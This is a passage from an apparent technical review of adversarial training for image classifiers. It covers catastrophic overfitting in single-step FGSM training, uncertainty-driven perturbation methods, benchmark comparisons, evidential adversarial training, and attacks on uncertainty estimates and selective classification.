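*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) proposes another mechanism, the loss of features that several classes share. A score for how much a network relies on these features dropped to 2.1 after the collapse, when robust accuracy was near zero. Because the score and robust accuracy fell together, this measurement does not show whether losing the features causes the collapse or results from it.

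In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at 8/255 and saved the weights every 100 batches, along with a running average of them. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The PGD accuracy of the averaged weights stayed between 44% and 46% throughout.

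Pan then moved gradually from the averaged weights to the current ones and measured the network along the way. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, but after the collapse, moving along the same path eliminated 69% to 77% of the robust accuracy. The training loss hardly changes in this direction, so its gradient does little to bring the weights back. This explains why the collapse persists and is compatible with the other accounts, which concern how the attack fails.

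Weak attacks can hide the collapse. As it happened, Pan's network appeared to become more robust under three-step PGD, reaching 86%, but ten-step PGD defeated it.

### Single-step training on uncertainty

Manunza compared FGSM training with single-step, single-sample UTA, both with a full step of 8/255. The networks were ResNet-18s with dropout, trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. FGSM training collapsed near iteration 4,700, which is around epoch 27 with 45,000 training images and batches of 256. Under UTA, accuracy against ten-step PGD also dropped, but later and by less.

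The pattern was similar on Fashion-MNIST at a radius of 0.2. FGSM training collapsed soon after it began, while performance under UTA training declined but not to zero. UTA also gave higher clean accuracy. Pagliardini and colleagues present the same comparison. In a third test, on the Wide ResNet with a Gaussian process and no spectral normalisation, FGSM collapsed at about epoch 15 and never recovered, while UTA dropped later and then recovered. With spectral normalisation, both methods fluctuated and neither was clearly better.

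The published curves are averages over three runs, which can make a collapse look milder than it is. If one of the three runs falls from 45% to zero and the other two stay at 45%, the average falls only to 30%. Individual runs would show whether UTA weakens the collapse or just makes it rarer.

Testing with PGD alone is another weakness. Pan and Yao include a method called ELLE, which encourages the loss to stay linear near each image. Over three runs, its accuracy averaged 50.7% under ten-step PGD with little variation, but 32.5% under AutoAttack with a standard deviation of 25.3 points. Two runs near 47% and one near 3% would produce those AutoAttack figures, so PGD probably missed a collapse in one run. Neither the thesis nor the 2022 paper gives AutoAttack results for single-step uncertainty-based training.

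There is also little theoretical reason to expect single-step UTA to have a large advantage over FGSM. With two classes, one full step of UTA produces the same image as FGSM whenever the network classifies the original correctly, so it can overshoot the boundary just as far. The methods can differ only on misclassified images or when there are more than two classes. Either difference might help, but neither study tests this.

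### Five samples and a shorter step

UTA with five dropout samples gave the strongest result. Manunza trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 at radii of 4/255, 6/255, 8/255 and 10/255, and tested each at its training radius using PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts. FGSM collapsed as the radius grew, and FGSM with a random starting point collapsed at a larger radius. UTA with one or two steps did not collapse at any of the four radii. It had higher clean accuracy than the loss-based methods and slightly lower robust accuracy than PGD.

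However, the methods did not all change the images by the same amount. The table shows the largest possible change at a radius of 8/255, assuming that every search except random-start FGSM starts from the original image.

| Method | Step size | Largest change | Pairs of passes per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | ε | 8/255 | 2 |
| Random-start FGSM | 1.25ε | 8/255 | 2 |
| PGD, two steps | ε/4 | 4/255 | 3 |
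| UTA, one step, five samples | ε/4 | 2/255 | 6 |
| UTA, two steps, five samples | ε/4 | 4/255 | 11 |

The experiment does not show that uncertainty prevented the collapse. One-step UTA covered only a quarter of the radius, and a short step can prevent the collapse without any measure of uncertainty. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) found that FGSM training with a step of 4/255 avoids it. Manunza names only the two FGSM methods as collapsing, so two-step PGD with the same short steps as UTA apparently did not collapse either. UTA also had a lower peak learning rate than the other methods, 0.1 instead of 0.2. In the comparison where UTA took a full step, its robustness did decline.

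The five-sample version needs as many passes as five-step PGD when it takes one step, and as many as ten-step PGD when it takes two. Anyone with enough compute for the two-step version could instead train with full PGD, which rarely collapses.

### Random starts and gradient alignment

By 2020, researchers had found remedies that required less computation. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) started FGSM from a random point within the radius instead of the original image. They found that this made FGSM training about as effective as PGD training, with each epoch taking as much computation as two epochs of ordinary training. An earlier method, free adversarial training, uses each backward pass to update both the perturbation and the weights, but has to repeat every batch several times.

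Random starts do not work at every radius. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, trained at 16/255 and measured 22.24% accuracy under a strong PGD attack, compared with 30.65% for ten-step PGD training. They argued that random starts help by shortening the perturbation, because the loss is closer to linear over a shorter distance, and rejected the idea that they help by making the training images more varied.

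A full FGSM step changes every pixel value by ε. A random start between −ε and ε, followed by a step of 1.25ε and projection back into that range, gives a root-mean-square change of about 0.89ε, so the perturbation is about 11% shorter on average. This small reduction fits the finding that random starts delay the collapse to larger radii but don't remove it.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed GradAlign, which adds a penalty when the loss gradient at an image points in a different direction from the gradient at a nearby point. This targets the curvature directly, but it is slow. In Pan and Yao's tests, GradAlign took 2.8 times as long as FGSM on CIFAR-10, and longer than PGD on Tiny-ImageNet.

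### The best single-step methods of 2025 and 2026

Pan and Yao compared more than twenty training methods using the same networks, data and schedule. The CIFAR-10 networks were ResNet-18s trained for 100 epochs. The benchmark keeps the weights from the epoch that did best against PGD on validation images. A network that collapses late can therefore still score well, which is why plain FGSM does not score zero.

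| Training method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.2% | 37.3% | 33 min |
| Random-start FGSM | 77.7% | 43.1% | 32 min |
| N-FGSM | 78.6% | 47.8% | 32 min |
| GradAlign | 79.4% | 48.0% | 94 min |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 80.5% | 48.6% | 30 min |
| GAT | 85.1% | 49.2% | 48 min |
| LIET | 80.7% | 50.0% | 43 min |
| NuAT | 81.0% | 50.1% | 49 min |
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.4% | 50.5% | 117 min |

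N-FGSM works like random-start FGSM but with stronger noise, which brings it within 3 points of PGD in about a quarter of the time. NuAT penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. LIET, from 2025, removes label information during training and comes within half a point of PGD's robustness while taking 37% as long.

The fastest methods vary in reliability on harder data. On CIFAR-100, AutoAttack accuracy fell to 14.4% for NuAT and 22.1% for GAT, compared with 26.9% for PGD with weight averaging. LIET reached 26.6%, but its clean accuracy was 50.5%, compared with PGD's 57.6%. On Tiny-ImageNet, LIET matched PGD's robustness in 40% of the time, but its clean accuracy was 3.3 points lower.

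Pan has since used the averaged weights to counter collapse. The method trains with a single-step attack and penalties similar to NuAT's, and resets the weights to their running average whenever validation accuracy under PGD falls more than 8 points below its best. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the resets, and none did with them. AutoAttack accuracy with the resets averaged 50.45%, about the same as PGD training with weight averaging. A run took 1.05 hours, versus about two hours for PGD training.

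The remedy is sensitive to its threshold. One run finished at 50.61% with a threshold of 8 points and at 7.94% with a threshold of 10, because the later reset used an average that had already deteriorated. The resets do not fix plain FGSM training, because its average eventually drifts too. As Pan acknowledges, four runs without a collapse are consistent with a true collapse rate of up to 53%. Pan also helped develop both LIET and the benchmark, so independent tests would be valuable.

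GAT has higher clean and robust accuracy than UDPR (85.1% and 49.2%, against 83.4% and 45.3%), even at a slightly larger radius (8/255, against 0.03). GAT also benefited from weight averaging, label smoothing (training towards slightly less certain labels) and 40 more epochs, so the gap does not show that its search is better.

Pan and Yao's benchmark does not include UDP. UDP might help most with the clean accuracy that LIET loses on harder datasets, since single-step UTA kept more clean accuracy than FGSM on Fashion-MNIST. Adding single-step UDP with a full step of ε to the benchmark would test this and take about as much compute as FGSM training.

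## Other uses of uncertainty in adversarial training, and how far the confidence can be trusted

Several other methods use some measure of uncertainty in adversarial training, but they use it differently from UDP, so their results are not direct evidence about UDP.

| Method | What uncertainty determines | What the search maximises |
|---|---|---|
| UDP | How to perturb each image | Predictive entropy |
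| Entropy regularisation | How confident the network should be | Loss minus weighted entropy |
| Distributional training | How much to vary the adversarial features | Disagreement or loss |
| Sample selection | Which samples to attack | Loss |
| Molecular sampling | Which new inputs to label | Disagreement within an ensemble |
| Evidential training | The form of the network's output | Change in the network's evidence |

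They also raise a question that accuracy figures cannot answer: whether a network's confidence still helps to identify its mistakes after adversarial training.

### Rewarding uncertain predictions

An entropy regulariser adds a reward for uncertain predictions to the ordinary loss:

L_ent = −log p_y − λH

Jin, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, combined this loss with PGD training. They also tried label smoothing, which gives the wrong classes a small share of the target probability. Both regularisers penalise confident predictions, whereas UDP trains the network to classify uncertain images with more confidence.

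Jin and colleagues used a strong reward, λ = 2. If the nine wrong classes in a ten-class problem have equal probabilities, this loss is lowest when the true class has a probability of about 0.33 and each wrong class about 0.074. A network at this minimum would classify every image correctly with only 33% confidence, so its probabilities could not be read as the chance of being right.

The regulariser also changes the attack, because the search maximises the combined loss. The search therefore favours perturbations that raise the loss and lower the entropy, so that the model makes confident mistakes, whereas UDP's search raises the entropy.

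The baseline was a ResNet-18 trained on an equal mix of clean and PGD losses at 8/255. The tests used 40-step PGD and 40-step CW, a related attack that compares the true class's logit with the highest logit among the other classes.

| Dataset | Training | Clean | PGD, 8/255 | CW, 8/255 | PGD, 16/255 | CW, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 86.47% | 43.03% | 43.63% | 10.26% | 10.66% |
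| CIFAR-10 | PGD with entropy reward | 87.87% | 45.95% | 44.52% | 19.56% | 17.79% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD with label smoothing | 88.31% | 44.79% | 43.75% | 18.30% | 17.09% |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 84.01% | 46.74% | 45.78% | 15.27% | 14.47% |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD | 59.65% | 19.62% | 19.33% | 4.73% | 5.10% |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD with entropy reward | 62.53% | 26.10% | 22.17% | 8.22% | 6.17% |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD with label smoothing | 62.83% | 24.05% | 21.02% | 6.69% | 5.40% |
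| CIFAR-100 | TRADES | 54.63% | 22.60% | 20.74% | 7.26% | 6.01% |

Both regularisers improved clean accuracy on both datasets. The gain in robustness at the training radius depends on the attack. On CIFAR-10, the entropy reward added 2.9 points under PGD but only 0.9 under CW, and on CIFAR-100 it added 6.5 under PGD and 2.8 under CW. The regulariser probably made the cross-entropy gradient less useful to PGD, so the CW figures are more reliable. The gain at 16/255 on CIFAR-10 is more convincing because it is at least 7 points under both attacks.

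Jin and colleagues also tried an attack adapted to the defence. The attack raised a label-smoothed loss, with the amount of smoothing chosen to do the most damage. Under this attack at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the entropy-regularised network had 45.05% accuracy and TRADES had 45.21%.

Part of the benefit may come from less overfitting. Jin and colleagues trained for 120 epochs without early stopping, so the PGD baseline had probably passed its most robust epoch. Comparing each method at its best epoch could show a smaller gain.

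Without adversarial training, the entropy-regularised network's apparent robustness came largely from gradient masking. The network kept 37.49% accuracy under ten-step PGD at 8/255, but only 5.01% under forty steps. Ten-step perturbations made on a different network reduced its accuracy to 13.26%, lower than those made with its own gradients. Random search also found adversarial examples for 6% of the images on which the gradient-based attack had failed. It found none for the network trained with both the regulariser and PGD.

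Jin and colleagues explain the combined method's robustness by how sensitive the logits are to changes in the pixels. Adding the entropy reward to PGD training cut this sensitivity from 10.69 to 0.84, while the gap between the true class's logit and the largest other logit fell from 6.12 to 1.12. The average ratio of gap to sensitivity rose from 0.64 to 2.99. If the network were linear, an attacker would need to move an image almost five times as far to change its predicted class. Yet accuracy under an ℓ2 attack of radius 0.5 rose only from 59.1% to 61.4%, so this local measure greatly overstates the gain in robustness.

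### Modelling uncertainty about the adversarial examples

PGD training normally uses one adversarial example per image at each update, and the network may overfit to it. In *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness via Uncertainty-Aware Distributional Adversarial Training*, Dong, Qu and colleagues (2024) instead treat that example as one draw from a distribution of possible attacks. The uncertainty in their method is about where other adversarial examples would fall among the network's internal features, not how unsure the network is of its answer.

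The method, UAD-AT, works as follows.

1. Run a ten-step search for an adversarial example and keep the last five intermediate images. Also use the corresponding images from the previous three epochs.
2. For each feature channel, compute the mean and standard deviation in each saved image, and measure how much these statistics vary between images.
3. Randomly shift and rescale the final adversarial example's features by amounts that match this variation.
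4. Take one gradient step that lowers the loss on the clean image, to get a version that the network is more likely to classify correctly.
5. Randomise the features of this easier image in the same way, and penalise disagreement between the two resulting predictions.

For example, if a channel's mean is 2.0 and varies between saved images with a standard deviation of 0.3, a random draw of 1 changes it to 2.3. Reusing images the search has already produced takes much less computation than running many searches per image.

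The prediction penalty resembles the one in TRADES, but it compares two randomised predictions instead of two fixed ones. UAD-AT also penalises differences in feature statistics and input gradients between the adversarial and easier images.

Dong and colleagues assume that the adversarial features follow a normal distribution. In a standard statistical test, 97.4% of the CIFAR-10 cases showed no significant departure from normality. This supports the approximation but does not prove that the distribution is normal, because the test can miss departures.

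The baselines included PGD, TRADES and five later methods. The table gives clean accuracy followed by AutoAttack accuracy for ResNet-18s trained and tested at 8/255.

| Dataset | PGD | TRADES | UAD-AT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 83.80% / 47.68% | 82.45% / 48.88% | 86.78% / 51.94% |
| CIFAR-100 | 57.39% / 23.18% | 54.36% / 23.14% | 62.19% / 27.16% |
| SVHN | 92.46% / 46.07% | 90.63% / 52.62% | 93.63% / 53.34% |
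| Tiny-ImageNet | 43.71% / 14.47% | 39.89% / 13.50% | 47.84% / 19.54% |

UAD-AT improves both clean and robust accuracy on all four datasets. On CIFAR-10, the most robust of the later baselines reached 50.29% accuracy under AutoAttack and 83.46% on clean images. UAD-AT scored 1.65 points higher under attack and 3.32 points higher on clean images. These figures are for the complete method, so they do not show how much of the gain comes from modelling uncertainty and how much from the easier reference images or the gradient penalty.

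### Choosing samples to attack or to label

Uncertainty can also be used to choose which training samples to attack. *Robust AI-ECG for Predicting Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (Yang, Peracchio and colleagues, 2025) does this with electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Its network is trained to detect signs that a child's left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, is pumping weakly. At each training iteration, the method ranks the recordings by predictive entropy and runs a 20-step PGD search on the top 30%.

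This method uses entropy to select the recordings, but it still searches for perturbations that raise the loss, so it lacks UDP's protection against moving a sample too far. It attacks the recordings closest to the network's decision boundary, which are also the easiest to push across it.

Yang and colleagues reduce the risk of unrealistic signals by perturbing an internal representation and decoding it back into an ECG, whereas the latent form of UDP has no decoder. Their method also includes a term meant to keep the new signal similar to the original, but its sign is wrong in the published formula. The formula subtracts a similarity score from the quantity that the search maximises, so it favours signals that differ more from the original.

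The ECG recordings came from one children's hospital in the United States, with 124,265 for training and 54,230 for testing. To imitate a smaller hospital, Yang and colleagues trained on a random 10% of the training set. The main outcome was a left ventricle that pumped out 40% or less of its blood per beat. Only 2.7% of the recordings came from patients with this condition, so the small training set had about 340 positive cases. The two baselines were an existing convolutional network and the same network with added noise in four frequency ranges that commonly affect real ECGs.

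Yang and colleagues report competitive performance with a tenth of the data, particularly in subgroups such as patients with pacemakers. Neither baseline uses adversarial training, so a gain over either one cannot be attributed to selecting uncertain samples. The selection may also help simply by changing the balance of the data. When a condition is rare, a network gives most recordings a low probability of showing it, so the recordings with the highest entropy probably include a disproportionate share of the positive cases.

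In models of molecules, a perturbed input can get a new label. Schwalbe-Koda, Tan and Gómez-Bombarelli (2021), in *Differentiable Sampling of Molecular Geometries with Uncertainty-based Adversarial Attacks*, trained ensembles of networks to predict a molecule's energy and the forces on its atoms. Their search moves the atoms towards arrangements on which the ensemble disagrees, while favouring arrangements that are physically likely. A quantum-chemical calculation then gives the energy and forces for each new arrangement, and the networks train on those values. This removes the mislabelling problem, because the new label is as accurate as the calculation however far the atoms move. An image classifier usually has no equivalent calculation, so UDP has to reuse the original label.

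### Evidential adversarial training

An ordinary classifier can assign a probability of 0.8 to a class without indicating how much evidence supports that figure. In evidential adversarial training (EV-AT), which Sournac and colleagues introduced in July 2026, the network outputs a non-negative amount of evidence e_c for each class c. Adding one to e_c gives α_c, and the α_c values together define a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over possible sets of class probabilities.

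The predicted probability of class c is α_c/S, where S is the sum of all the α values. A larger S means the distribution is more tightly concentrated around the prediction.

| α for three classes | Predicted probabilities | S | Standard deviation for the first class |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 3 | 0.24 |
| (8, 1, 1) | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 10 | 0.12 |
| (80, 10, 10) | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 100 | 0.04 |

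The last two rows give the same prediction and the same predictive entropy, but the network reports far more evidence in the last one.

The loss on clean images has two parts. The first rewards evidence for the true class y. In the paper's equation it is the negative log of the true class's average probability under the Dirichlet distribution, which simplifies to:

L = −log(α_y/S)

This is the ordinary cross-entropy, so increasing S doesn't lower the loss if the predicted probabilities stay the same. For example, if the first class is correct, the loss is 0.223 for both (8, 1, 1) and (80, 10, 10). However, the paper's training settings list a different loss, the expected negative log-likelihood, which averages −log p_y over the Dirichlet distribution. This loss is 0.236 for (8, 1, 1) and 0.224 for (80, 10, 10), so it slightly rewards extra evidence for a correct prediction.

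The second part penalises evidence for wrong classes. It removes the evidence for the true class and measures how far the remaining distribution is from (1, 1, 1), which represents no evidence. For example, (8, 3, 1) becomes (1, 3, 1) and incurs a penalty, while (8, 1, 1) becomes (1, 1, 1) and incurs none.

The full objective adds a penalty for changes under attack:

min over θ of E₍x,y₎ [ L_EV(α, y) + β · max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of D(log α, log α′) ]

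Here L_EV is the two-part loss on the clean image, α′ is the output for the perturbed image, and D is a modified Kullback-Leibler divergence. Because of the logarithms, doubling an α from 2 to 4 counts as much as doubling it from 20 to 40. As in TRADES, the search does not use the label. It looks for the largest change in evidence, which may lead to an uncertain prediction or a confident wrong one.

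Sournac and colleagues compared EV-AT with six other methods on CIFAR-10, using a WideResNet-34-10 and three random seeds. With basic data augmentation, EV-AT reached 88.16% clean accuracy and 55.38% under AutoAttack at 8/255. PGD training reached 85.11% and 51.63%. The most robust baseline, IKL-AT, applies the same divergence to ordinary logits and reached 85.04% and 56.18%. EV-AT's accuracy was 3.1 points higher than IKL-AT's on clean images and 0.8 points lower under attack.

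Much of EV-AT's robustness comes from adversarial weight perturbation. In tests with a different augmentation, AugMix, removing weight perturbation cut AutoAttack accuracy from 56.15% to 49.97%, while clean accuracy hardly changed. The plain PGD baseline did not use weight perturbation, so comparing it with EV-AT does not isolate the effect of the evidential loss. A better test replaced only the evidential loss with cross-entropy. This reduced clean accuracy from 86.88% to 83.89% and AutoAttack accuracy from 56.15% to 55.23%, so the evidential loss seems to help clean accuracy most.

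### Attacks on the uncertainty estimate

An attacker may want to change a network's confidence without changing its answer. Raising the network's uncertainty on many inputs could overwhelm the people who review uncertain cases, and lowering it on a doubtful case could get that case accepted without review.

Training on uncertain images may not protect well against such attacks. In Manunza's CIFAR-10 test, accuracy under UTA was 60% after UTA training and 76% after PGD training. These figures measure how often the attack changed the answer, so they are only indirect evidence about the uncertainty estimate.

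PGD training may also protect better than UDP training against confident mistakes, because the network trains on images that it confidently misclassifies. With two classes, UDP produces few such images.

Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, argue that standard adversarial training already protects uncertainty estimates. Their theory covers two classes, A and B, with unlimited training data. Let z be the true probability that an image belongs to class A, and let q be the network's predicted probability. Ordinary training leads to q = z. If an attacker can shift the prediction by b, the average loss on attacked images becomes:

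−z log(q − b) − (1 − z) log(1 − q − b)

Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives:

q = z − b(2z − 1)

With z = 0.9 and b = 0.2, the prediction falls from 0.9 to 0.74 and its entropy rises from 0.325 to 0.573. Adversarial training therefore makes the network less confident than the data justify. An attacker trying to make the network overconfident must first offset this extra entropy. Maximizing the entropy instead requires moving the input to the decision boundary, which adversarial training makes harder.

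The theory treats b as fixed, although training is also meant to reduce it. The theory also depends on the label being ambiguous. If z is exactly 1, the second term disappears and the loss is lowest at q = 1, so the argument does not explain low confidence on images with only one possible label. A higher starting entropy also does not limit how far an attack can reduce it.

Ledda and colleagues then tested 23 adversarially trained models from RobustBench, 15 for CIFAR-10 and eight for ImageNet. For each of 8,000 test images per dataset, they used 150 steps of PGD to minimize the entropy, and then to maximize it. The difference between the two results is the image's uncertainty span. The attacks had radii of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The table shows some of the results.

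| Dataset and model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Average uncertainty span |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 (2022) | 85.71% | 52.48% | 0.335 |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 (2023) | 93.27% | 71.07% | 0.368 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 (2019) | 87.03% | 49.25% | 0.821 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 (2023) | 93.69% | 63.89% | 0.920 |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-L (2023) | 78.02% | 58.48% | 1.348 |
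| ImageNet, ResNet-50 (2019) | 62.56% | 29.22% | 2.272 |

The maximum entropy is 2.303 for CIFAR-10 and 6.908 for ImageNet. Attackers could therefore move the entropy by 15% to 40% of its full range on the CIFAR-10 models in the table, and by 20% to 33% on the ImageNet models. More robust models tended to have smaller spans, but the relationship was weak. One CIFAR-10 model had an even smaller span of 0.149, which Ledda and colleagues mark as unreliable because the model's design can mask gradients.

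An uncertainty estimate can have a small span and still not be useful. A network that gave every image the same probabilities would have a span of zero, but its uncertainty would carry no information. The ResNet-18 in the first row has a small span partly because it is uncertain about almost everything. On clean images, its average confidence was 39 points below its accuracy.

Most of the models were underconfident, as the theory predicts. On clean images, 14 of the 15 CIFAR-10 models and seven of the eight ImageNet models had higher accuracy than confidence. After an attack that lowered their entropy, five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models became overconfident.

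Another test attacked images from classes that were not in the training data. It measured how well entropy separated these unfamiliar images from familiar ones for six CIFAR-10 models. The score was AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image has higher entropy than a randomly chosen familiar one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

For a WideResNet-70-16, AUROC on unfamiliar CIFAR-100 classes fell from 0.836 to 0.674 after an attack at 8/255. For the WideResNet-28-10 in the table, it fell from 0.840 to 0.348, so the model usually rated the attacked unfamiliar images as more familiar than CIFAR-10 images. This model's resistance to ordinary attacks (63.89% robust accuracy) did not protect its uncertainty estimate. Three of the six models were also poor at detecting handwritten digits as unfamiliar before any attack, with AUROCs between 0.602 and 0.668.

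Ledda and colleagues conclude that robust models need no special defence against uncertainty attacks. Their results support the weaker conclusion that some robust models limit the damage. The tables include no undefended model, so the claim that undefended models do much worse relies on the group's earlier work.

They acknowledge that the theory covers only two classes and assumes that training reaches an equilibrium, that stronger attacks may exist, and that the experiments use only the entropy of single networks. They did not test epistemic uncertainty, because publicly available robust models rarely provide an estimate of it. None of the models was trained with UDP.

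### Selective classification

Confidence is most useful when a system can decline to answer. In selective classification, the system accepts a prediction if its uncertainty is below a threshold and passes the other cases to a person or another system. Coverage is the share of cases it accepts. A good uncertainty estimate is higher for wrong predictions than for correct ones, so the system rejects the mistakes first.

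Suppose a network classifies five images and its answers, from most to least certain, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. If the system accepts only the first three, coverage is 60%. One of those three is wrong, so the error rate among accepted answers is 33%. The generalised risk is the share of all images that are accepted errors, which here is one in five, or 20%.

As coverage rises from 20% to 100% in steps of 20 points, the generalised risk is 0%, 0%, 20%, 20% and 40%. Plotting these values against coverage gives the generalised risk-coverage curve. The area under this curve, the AUGRC, is 0.12 here, which papers often write as 12. A lower AUGRC is better. It would be 8 if both mistakes came last and 32 if both came first.

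AUGRC depends on both accuracy and the ranking of errors. If a is the accuracy, then:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · a(1 − a) + (1 − a)²/2

AUROC here is the probability that the network is more confident in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen mistake. In the example, this holds for five of the six pairs, so AUROC is 0.833. The first term measures how badly the network ranks its errors, and the second would remain even if the ranking were perfect.

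The 2026 benchmark by Sournac and colleagues includes both measures. The table gives percentages, with AUGRC multiplied by 100, for a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10 with basic augmentation. AWP is adversarial weight perturbation. TRADES-EMFF combines TRADES with evidence from several sets of features.

| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Clean AUROC | Attacked AUROC | Clean AUGRC | Attacked AUGRC |
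|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 85.11 | 51.63 | 86.78 | 97.49 | 2.79 | 12.32 |
| PGD with AWP | 85.28 | 53.57 | 85.07 | 96.56 | 2.96 | 11.64 |
| TRADES | 84.53 | 52.92 | 79.90 | 93.01 | 3.83 | 12.82 |
| TRADES with AWP | 84.89 | 55.85 | 81.03 | 93.88 | 3.58 | 11.26 |
| IKL-AT | 85.04 | 56.18 | 81.42 | 93.21 | 3.48 | 11.27 |
| TRADES-EMFF | 84.97 | 50.35 | 80.09 | 93.19 | 3.67 | 14.03 |
| EV-AT | 88.16 | 55.38 | 85.68 | 96.98 | 2.20 | 10.70 |

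Several methods were more robust than PGD training but worse at ranking their errors. AutoAttack accuracy was 1.3 to 4.6 points higher for TRADES, TRADES with AWP and IKL-AT, but their AUROC was 5 to 7 points lower on clean images and about 4 points lower under attack. For TRADES, the poorer ranking outweighed the gain in accuracy. Its AUGRC under attack had a ranking term of 1.74, up from 0.63 for PGD, and an accuracy term of 11.08, down from 11.70.

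The paper's discussion describes IKL-AT and TRADES with AWP as weak on attacked AUGRC, but they have the two lowest (best) values among the baselines. They are weak on AUROC, and their high accuracy offsets this in AUGRC, which combines accuracy with how well a method ranks its errors. Accuracy also helps EV-AT, which has the best AUGRC. It ranks errors much better than the TRADES-based methods but slightly worse than plain PGD training, which it beats on AUGRC because it makes fewer mistakes.

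The attacked AUROCs of 93% to 97% may overstate how far the confidence can be trusted. AutoAttack only has to change the model's answer, so many of its successful images may end just past the decision boundary, where confidence is low. An attacker who wants the mistake to go unnoticed would push the image further past the boundary, where confidence is higher.

Results under 100-step PGD, which keeps raising the loss, support this explanation. PGD-trained networks with cutout augmentation (which hides part of each training image) had an AUGRC of 15.54 under this attack and 12.20 under AutoAttack. AutoAttack therefore does not seem to be the stronger test of confidence, although it is the stronger test of accuracy.

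EV-AT's advantage is also smaller under 100-step PGD. With cutout, its AUGRC was 0.27 below that of TRADES with AWP, compared with 0.75 below under AutoAttack. A difference in uncertainty scores may explain part of this change. The 100-step test used predictive entropy for every method. The main results apparently used a different score for EV-AT, since its clean AUGRC was 2.64 there and 2.85 in the 100-step test, while the baselines' clean figures did not change.

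The effect of poor ranking is clearest at a fixed error rate. With AugMix, keeping the error rate at 5% under AutoAttack meant accepting only 26% of predictions for TRADES with AWP, 23% for IKL-AT and 18% for TRADES-EMFF. A system using any of these methods would have to handle the remaining attacked images some other way.

The benchmark does not include UDP, but one of its experiments tests whether a search aimed at uncertainty produces a more reliable confidence estimate. Sournac and colleagues replaced EV-AT's search for changes in evidence with an ordinary search for high loss and kept the rest of the method the same.

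| Search used in EV-AT | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Clean AUROC | Attacked AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in evidence | 86.88% | 56.15% | 83.60% | 95.93% |
| Loss on the true label | 87.62% | 54.89% | 86.87% | 98.40% |

The loss-based search ranked errors better and gave higher clean accuracy, but its robust accuracy was 1.3 points lower. The paper gives no intervals for this comparison, but the gains in AUROC are larger than the variation between seeds in its main CIFAR-10 results with basic augmentation. In this experiment, attacking the uncertainty estimate made it less reliable than attacking the loss did.
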